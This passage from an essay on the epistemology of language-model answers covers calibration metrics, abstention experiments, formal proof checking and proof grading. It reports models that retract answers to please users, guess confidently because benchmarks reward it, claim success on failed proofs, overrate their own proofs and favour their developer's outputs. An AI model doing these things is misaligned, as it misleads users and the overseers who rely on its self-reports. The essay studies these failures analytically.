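Early attempts to find such states were unsuccessful. In another paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, which Millière and Buckner summarise, probes trained to detect a model's representation of truth did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. A failed probe doesn't show that there was nothing to find, but success on one set of statements is poor evidence of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have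 no states that meet their requirements, and think it would then not be very useful to describe the models as having beliefs.

Whether models have beliefs is therefore an open question, but less depends on it than the argument from belief suggests. If models have no beliefs, they have no doxastic justification. We can still ask whether adequate grounds exist for an output and whether the output depends on them, as *The Polite Liar* does when it assesses assertions and leaves internal states aside. A model without beliefs could not believe that the formulary page supports its answer, but it might still reliably label its answers as supported or unsupported, which would be enough for the nurse.

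### Indifference to truth

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter, such as a student trying to sound knowledgeable about a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. They accept that it will often be right, since true sentences are often likely continuations of human writing, but a human bullshitter is often right too. They call output "soft" bullshit if it merely shows this indifference, and "hard" bullshit if the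 speaker also intends to mislead people about what he is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind.

The first case proves little about justification. A thermometer has no intentions and doesn't care about the temperature, but its readings are good evidence of what the temperature is. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider a similar objection, that a rock doesn't care about truth either. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. This difference helps explain why ChatGPT's mistakes mislead people, but not why its correct answers would lack support.

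The point about evolution counts against the second case, because a system can track truth as a means to producing convincing text. That case also describes only part of how developers now train models. When they reward answers in mathematics only if a computer has verified them, a model gets no reward for merely sounding convincing. Millière and Buckner discuss an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that even training on human ratings may favour internal states that help a model get facts right.

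Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the critique more completely, arguing that it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, keeps the concept but applies it to models that answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true. She argues that models can do this, but that suitable guardrails can prevent it, so the charge may be fair to some systems and not others. Her version is the most useful here because it makes the charge depend on whether a given system checks its answers before giving them.

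Pritchard draws different evidence from how models react to correction. When a user points out that an answer is false, the model usually retracts it at once. He argues that a confused person would not give in so easily, and that a person trying to deceive would probably insist on the false claim. He therefore rejects confusion and deception as explanations in favour of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that the system is fundamentally unconcerned with whether its output is true.

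But a model may also retract because it learned in training to agree with users. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. This would also explain why models asked for evidence for a false claim have tended to defend it with more false claims, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention. A user who asks for evidence seems to accept the claim, while one who calls it false rejects it, and the model goes along with both.

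One way to test this is to challenge a model's correct answers as well as its incorrect ones. Suppose it retracts 90 of 100 wrong answers when a user objects. If it also retracts 90 of 100 right answers, its retractions depend on the objection and not on whether the answer was right. If it retracts only 10 of the right answers, it is responding to something connected with the truth, and Pritchard's diagnosis looks wrong. Equal retraction rates would still leave open whether the model had represented the right answer internally and then overridden it to please the user. Even if it had, the nurse couldn't treat a retraction as evidence that the first answer was wrong.

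### Reliable but easily wrong

Pritchard grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it gives accurate answers with high probability, but argues that people can't gain knowledge just by trusting it. His reason is that knowledge requires modal safety (which is unrelated to AI safety), meaning that a person knows something only if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. People who simply trust generative AI could easily have ended up with a false belief, even when the one they formed is true, so they don't know what it tells them. This is his main argument, and it doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs.

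Pritchard uses an imagined parachute to show that something can be reliable without being safe. The parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it nearly fail every time someone pulls the cord, so he thinks nobody should trust it. He adds that skydivers carry a second parachute so that they could not easily be left without a working one, not because the first has a low success rate.

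This example is less clear than it seems, because probability alone would explain our reaction. A 1% chance of death is far too high for most people, and a second parachute reduces it to 0.01% if the two fail independently.

Pritchard's lottery example separates the ideas better. Someone concludes from the long odds alone that their ticket has lost. They are almost certainly right, but Pritchard says they don't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few coloured balls had fallen slightly differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers are very careful to print the right numbers. Pritchard asks how you would feel if a friend tore up your ticket merely because of the odds.

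Suppose a lottery ticket has one chance in 10 million of winning, and newspapers misprint one winning number in 100,000. Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper is then 100 times more likely to be wrong about it than someone who concludes from the odds alone that the ticket lost is to be wrong about that. If the newspaper reader has knowledge and the other person doesn't, as Pritchard's account seems to imply, then knowledge requires more than a low enough chance of error.

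Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the faulty parachute because it sometimes fabricates facts, and even sources to support them. In his view, it is accurate by default, but it can easily produce a false answer because it is indifferent to truth. The argument from safety therefore draws on the argument from indifference. This step isn't necessary, since answers that could easily have been wrong are unsafe whatever the cause.

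Asking the same question in 100 slightly different wordings can illustrate safety, though Pritchard does not propose this as a test. Suppose two dosage systems each get 99% of a hospital's test questions right. The first gives the right dose, 300 mg, for all 100 wordings of a nurse's question. The second gives 300 mg for 85 wordings and other figures for the remaining 15. If the nurse happens to use one of the 85, both systems give her the right dose, but the second could easily have given her a wrong one. The second system can still score 99% overall if its answers vary with the wording on only a few questions.

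Passing this test would not guarantee safety. A system that answered 300 mg for every drug would get all 100 versions right, but the same method would fail on the next drug. We would also need to vary the drug and the child's weight and see whether the answer changed correctly. How much we should vary the question depends on what counts as forming a belief "in the same way", which is the generality problem again.

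Pritchard's comparison with newspapers depends on how finely he divides each source. Newspapers print many mistakes, but he considers only their lottery results, which they check carefully. He treats generative AI as a single source, so its invented citations count against everything it outputs. If we divide its answers as finely as he divides a newspaper's contents, it might not easily get a dose wrong when calculating from a formulary page in the input, even if it easily gets citations wrong when producing them from memory. Pritchard could reply that someone who merely trusts the system can't tell which kind of answer they have. But that is a reason to find out which kinds could easily be wrong, and fabrications in some answers don't show that nearly every answer could be.

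Even if Pritchard's argument succeeds, it is about knowledge, not justification. The lottery player has excellent evidence that the ticket lost. In the misprint case, the system's answer of 200 mg is well supported but false, so it can't be safe. A lack of safety would imply a lack of justification only if justification required safety, and Pritchard doesn't argue that it does.

He also accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. A nurse who receives the answer 300 mg and then checks it against the formulary can know the dose, because her belief no longer rests on the system alone. He leaves open that future systems might be trustworthy, but he doubts that AI agents will be, because developers usually describe them as extensions of generative AI. A system could also become safer by withholding answers it could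 easily have got wrong, if it can identify them.

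## The view that models can judge their own answers

Many researchers who run experiments on language models think that current models can at least partly identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong. They can hold this view without deciding whether models have beliefs or whether a reliable answer amounts to knowledge.

Most of the evidence for it concerns whether answers are right, so it bears only indirectly on whether models can judge support.

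In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) divide metacognition into monitoring, which includes judging whether an answer is right, and control, which means acting on that judgement. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. It might have low confidence in a drug dose but still give a nurse that figure. The survey cites some researchers who report behaviour that resembles human metacognition, and others who conclude that models are still far from giving effective confidence judgements.

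### Calibration and discrimination

A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

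$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is a perfect score.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which Wu and Zhang also used for their face classifier. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

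Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right.

| System | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right) and 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | about 0.79 |
| C | 95% on the 70 right answers and 85% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1 |

For system B, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of these pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence. The two are tied in another 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 354. The AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

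A hospital that knew only the calibration error could not choose between A and B. System A's 70% is accurate, but it doesn't help the nurse decide which answers to check. With system B, she can check the 40 answers marked 40%, which contain 24 of the 30 mistakes. With system C, she could find every mistake once she learned that the answers marked 85% are wrong. Relabelling system C's 95% as 100% and its 85% as 0% would make its confidence perfect. Relabelling can't help the nurse find system A's mistakes, because system A gives every answer the same number.

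AUROC also depends on the questions. If half of them are trivial and half are impossible, almost any system will separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists deal with this by comparing a person's confidence with how well the person does the task. In signal detection theory, a person choosing between two answers relies on an internal signal that varies from trial to trial. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the signals that the two answers typically produce. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would explain how well the person's confidence separates right choices from wrong ones, if that confidence made full use of the signal.

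The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, measures what Liu and colleagues call metacognitive efficiency. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has a ratio of 0.5, so their confidence reflects much less evidence than their choice did. A ratio above 1 suggests that their confidence draws on extra information, such as noticing a slip after answering. These measures assume that the signals follow a particular distribution. Some researchers now prefer to calculate how much information confidence carries about correctness, which relies less on that assumption.

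### Asking a model whether it is right

The modern case for this view begins with Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers first gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability they assigned to each option. The largest models were well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

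Most real questions don't come with options, so Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer open questions, then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true", which they called P(True), as its confidence. Larger models did better at this, and models improved further when they saw several of their other attempts at a question before judging one. Because the model judges its own work, any bias towards its own answers would affect the result.

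They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it, a quantity they called P(IK), for "I know". The models predicted this well on the kinds of questions used in training. The ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

The result most relevant to justification is that P(IK) rose when the researchers added a relevant source document to the input, and when they added hints to a mathematical problem. A system like this would presumably become more confident about a dose when given the formulary page. We would expect this if its confidence depended on its grounds for the answer, but its confidence might also rise with a page that mentions the drug without giving the dose.

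### Using confidence to decide whether to answer

Kadavath and colleagues showed that researchers could extract useful confidence from a model, but this left open whether the model itself uses it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by giving models the chance to decline to answer. The study, mainly from Google DeepMind and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

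The researchers took 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and gave each one four answer options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options ranged in plausibility from another scientist to "Golden Gate". In the first phase, the models had to choose one option. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence, after correcting it using a separate set of questions. The correction divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The best constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, so its uncorrected probabilities were far too extreme. After correction, its calibration error was 0.046 and its AUROC was 0.90.

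In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence from the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and an increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues also considered whether it was simply avoiding questions that were difficult, that had certain wording, or for which relevant text was hard to retrieve, but confidence had an effect roughly ten times larger than any of these factors.

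These abstentions, however, raised accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when GPT-4o had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If its underlying choices had stayed the same, it would have been right on about 337 of the 566 questions it declined, or 60%. Its abstentions followed its confidence only loosely. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90), so withholding the 566 least confident answers instead would have removed far more of the mistakes.

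The instructions may partly explain why the model declined to answer. They included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and advice to be "safe", although every question had a correct option. The warning could have made the model less confident that any option was correct, so that it declined even when its top choice was right.

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in the third phase the researchers changed Gemma's internal activations directly. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which Gemma was much more confident in its answer than in abstaining, and separately over 25 on which the margin was small. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal states. Adding this direction while Gemma processed 500 other questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting the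 direction should lower it.

Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting between the answers and abstaining, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

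This shows that something inside Gemma controls whether it answers, but it is less clear that it is confidence. The researchers chose their 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the direction they found might represent a general inclination to abstain. Strengthening that inclination would produce the same result. The 67% estimate has a similar weakness, because it counts the probability of the abstain option as part of confidence, and Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable.

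Even if the direction represents confidence, Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Its AUROC was only 0.62, and a probe trained on its internal activations reached 0.59. The strongest push towards high confidence raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma seems to have had a working mechanism for controlling whether it answered, but little good information for that mechanism to use.

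Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in their own answers in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, though, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. The researchers suggest that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something that affects behaviour, although a signal can do that without being accurate.

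### Training models to report what they know

Developers can also train a model to judge its answers better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. They then compared each "yes" or "no" with whether the model had answered correctly.

The rate at which a model's self-reports agree with its results can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its self-reports agreed with its results 90.7% of the time. It could have raised that agreement to 92.7% by saying "yes" in every self-report. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also have raised their agreement this way.

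Park and colleagues therefore used a measure related to meta-d′, which they call type 2 d′:

$$d'_{\text{type2}}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model outputs "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer. The false alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If we treat system B's 90% as "yes" and its 40% as "no", its hit rate is 54/70, its false alarm rate is 6/30, and its score is about 1.59. A model that outputs "yes" equally often for right and wrong answers scores zero. Park and colleagues describe a score of about 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

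Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. The models failed in different ways. Claude was wrong only 4.4% of the time when it said it knew the answer, but it was right 82% of the time when it said it didn't know, like Radford's Albert, who knows more history than he thinks.

To improve these judgements, Park and colleagues made many copies of a small model, each with slightly different random changes to its weights. They scored every copy on both its answers and its self-reports, moved the original's weights towards the changes that scored best, and repeated the process. When a copy claimed to know an answer, it earned two points if the answer was right and none if it was wrong. When it said it didn't know, it earned one point whether the answer was right or wrong. Rewarding only accurate self-reports would have let a model succeed by answering wrongly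 on purpose and saying that it didn't know.

| Model | Type 2 d′ before | Type 2 d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

After training, the small models were about as good at judging their own answers as the much larger commercial models. They still made many mistakes. When Qwen2.5 3B claimed to know an answer, it was wrong 30% of the time, down from 54% before training.

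A model could improve its score by learning which kinds of trivia question it usually gets right, without learning anything about individual answers. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by teaching a model invented facts, then training it to judge whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its judgements about the invented facts improved, even though it had never been trained to judge whether it knew them. The improvement also carried over to other sets of questions and other languages. These results are evidence against a shortcut that works on only one set of questions, but they don't settle whether the model's confidence depends on knowledge about itself.

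Other kinds of training can make a model's confidence less well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions as 0.007 after it had learned to predict text, and 0.074 after later training that included human ratings. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their models, and found that dividing the raw scores by 2.5 mostly corrected it. If such a simple correction works, the later training probably distorted the scores without destroying the information in them. It made the models more like system C than system A in the earlier example.

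### Why models guess

Models often state much too much confidence in their answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was below 30%, and that most models had calibration errors above 70%. But the exam's organisers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, which makes models look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary set of questions.

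Kalai and colleagues propose an explanation for why models give confident wrong answers instead of answering "I don't know". The problem begins when a model learns to predict text. Suppose its training data mention someone's birthday only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. The model can't work out the date from a pattern, but it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it outputs one. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

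Their more general result compares producing text with recognising valid text. Take a collection of statements in which half are valid and half are randomly chosen errors, and use the model's own probabilities to classify them. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share it misclassifies (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

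Here $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training data. Suppose a model has no information about a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364 for classifying a statement as valid, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is therefore wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half of the examples, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With $\delta=0$, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is very close to the true rate of 364/365.

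This model is well calibrated because it gives each date the right probability, but it still outputs a wrong date nearly every time. Good calibration therefore doesn't stop a model from giving false answers unless something makes it decline to answer when its confidence is low.

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

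On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. By accuracy alone, o4-mini did better, despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. Under instructions that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, so it had been declining questions that it could sometimes get right.

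Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model in advance how much an error will cost. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ should answer when its expected score is above zero:

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t .$$

At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

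This rule rewards both calibration and discrimination, as the three imaginary systems show. At $t=0.75$, system A's confidence is always 70%, so it never answers and scores zero. System B answers the 60 questions marked 90% and scores 54 − 6 × 3 = 36. System C's confidence is above 75% on all 100 questions, so it answers them all and scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, despite its perfect AUROC.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. They also tried a simple check: the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were inconsistent, the model declined to answer when errors were penalized, and otherwise chose the better of the two. The average scores per question were as follows.

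| Model | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 1, with the check | Error costs 3 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 | Below zero |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Below zero |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.26 | Below zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.17 | Below zero |

The last column gives scores without the check. At the higher penalties, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question, which scores zero. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right when the penalty for an error was three points, and fewer than 90% when it was nine.

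With one exception, the models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. The check improved every model's score at every penalty, so comparing two of its own answers gave each model useful information that it had not used by default. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and the models may be less overconfident on questions that people ordinarily ask. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

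### Self-knowledge and action

In the middle of a longer task, an AI agent may have to decide whether to do the next step itself, use a tool or ask a person. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight developers, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see whether self-knowledge guides such decisions.

Wang first measured each model's performance on 5,000 questions in eight subject areas. The models could predict their strengths and weaknesses to some extent, but they were generally overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.083 and 0.526. They were worse at predicting their success on tasks that combined two areas. Average confidence on these tasks was above 73% for every model, but accuracy was always below 54%.

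The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts that required different skills. Wang counted a "confident failure" when a model did a part in one of its weak areas without help and got it wrong. With no special information, the models failed this way on 60% of the parts in their weak areas. Telling them their scores from the earlier test made no significant difference. When an outside program used the same scores to decide which parts the model could do alone, the rate fell to 14.3%.

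Wang concludes that the way to make agents safer is outside control rather than better self-knowledge, but the experiment only partly supports this. Any part of a task that goes to a tool or a person cannot count as a confident failure, whether or not the model would have got it right. A program that took away every part in a weak area would therefore have a failure rate of zero, however much useful work it prevented. The drop to 14.3% shows that the program restricted the models, but not that it chose well which parts to take away. The paper also gives the overall reduction as 76% in some places and 62% in another, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

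The models didn't benefit from being told their own scores. A model could reasonably ignore its score for a whole subject if it had good grounds for a particular answer, since the score is only a crude guide to a single question. But the models failed on most of these parts, so in general they either had no such grounds or misjudged them.

This is compatible with what Kumaran and colleagues found. They asked whether a model's confidence in an answer affects its decision to give it, and confidence can have that effect even if the model rarely declines when it should. In the last phase of the study, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold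 of 46%.

Given the same instructions, Gemma had the opposite problem and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model reword the prompt in 20 ways, and used the version that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma's confidence predicted when it would abstain. So whether Gemma acted on its confidence depended on wording that most users would have no reason to think about.

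## The view that justification lies in a check others can run

Whether Gemma acted on its doubts depended on the wording of its prompt, so a user might reasonably stop asking models how sure they are. On the fourth view, little would be lost, because the support for an output comes from an argument that other people can check, and the system's own opinion is secondary. A theorem with a valid proof is well supported whether the model that wrote the proof is 99% confident in it or 10%.

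The view concerns propositional justification, which depends on whether good grounds exist, not on whether the system relied on them. A model might guess a theorem and find the proof afterwards, much as Lehrer's lawyer trusted the cards before he found a sound argument. How a source reaches its conclusions normally matters to anyone who wants to rely on its next answer, but if that answer also comes with a proof, the user can check it.

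Supporters of this view must decide whether anyone needs to have run the check. Mathematics is the natural test case, because a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to establish its conclusion, and computers can now check some proofs completely. An unread proof may be valid, but until someone checks it, readers can judge it only by its author's track record.

### How a proof assistant works

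A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning. Most of the AI results described below use one called Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that if a whole number n is even, then n + 2 is even.

1. The author writes the definitions and the statement. Here, "n is even" means that n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. The author writes a proof, often as a series of short commands called tactics, such as a command to simplify an equation.
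3. Lean runs the tactics and builds a complete proof in a much more basic language. In this case, the complete proof takes the k for which n = 2k and supplies k + 1 as the number that makes n + 2 even.
4. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the complete proof against a fixed list of rules. One rule allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The kernel also has to confirm that 2k + 2 equals 2(k + 1). If the proof had supplied k + 2 instead, the two sides would be 2k + 2 and 2k + 4, and the kernel would reject it.
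5. The kernel compares what the proof establishes with the original statement, and accepts the proof only if they match.

Lean's kernel checks the finished proof even if a tactic contains a bug or a language model wrote the proof by trial and error. Users therefore need to trust the kernel, but not the proof's author or most of Lean's code. The kernel is short enough for specialists to read and to rewrite independently as a cross-check.

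Trusting the check still means trusting a reliable process, so this view keeps reliabilism. But the process that has to be reliable is a short program people can inspect, rather than a huge network.

### What the kernel leaves unchecked

A Lean proof can use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but an author can add more. If an added axiom contradicts the others, anything can be proved, including false statements such as 15 × 20 = 200. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file can still run, though with a warning. Lean can also settle a calculation by running compiled code, but anyone who relies on the result then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

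These gaps are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a theorem depends on. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, notes that LeanMarathon formalised seven theorems related to Erdős problems without any "sorry" placeholders.

Checking that the formal statement matches what its author meant is harder. Suppose the author had defined an even number as any n that equals a × k for some whole numbers a and k. Every whole number meets this definition, since n = n × 1, so the kernel would accept a proof that 7 is even. The proof would be valid, but the definition would be wrong, and the kernel has nothing to compare it with.

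Misstated conjectures are also likely to be easier to settle than correctly stated ones. *OEIS Open* (2026) makes this point about its own collection of formalised conjectures on sequences of whole numbers, some of which are probably misstated. A system that tries many conjectures may therefore do best on the misstated ones. However, a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found none misstated.

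In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the result but not the argument in the paper.

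In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics, and described this as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hostile to the announcement, objects that the official problem description accepts a weak sense of "existence" only if the proof also establishes further properties, and that OpenAI's proof establishes only the weak sense. This objection could hold even if the proof contains no errors, because it depends on comparing the statement OpenAI proved with the one the prize asks for, which people still have to do. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, says that the physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills material mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the prose claims.

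### Proofs that people have to grade

Models also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no kernel can check. By early 2025, leading models were scoring as well as top human competitors in contests that asked only for numerical answers, but those scores did not show whether the models could prove anything.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried each problem four times, and experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs out of seven points. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 scored below 5%. Models often skipped crucial steps by calling them trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always continue.

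These scores show that success on numerical answers was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. They don't measure how often a right answer came with an unsound argument, since most of the problems asked for a proof and had no final answer. Correct reasoning could also end in a wrong answer. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of a problem, but then gave only 2 as its final answer.

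People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. Petrov and colleagues mention two exceptions among the 264 attempts, in which OpenAI's o3 reported that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

Models were also poor graders, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9. A newer model, o4-mini, came closer to the human grades but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

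Later systems soon overtook these results. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, by writing proofs in prose within the contest's time limits. Former IMO medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification.

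### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a model that writes them, instead of rewarding correct final answers. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.

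The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, it earns

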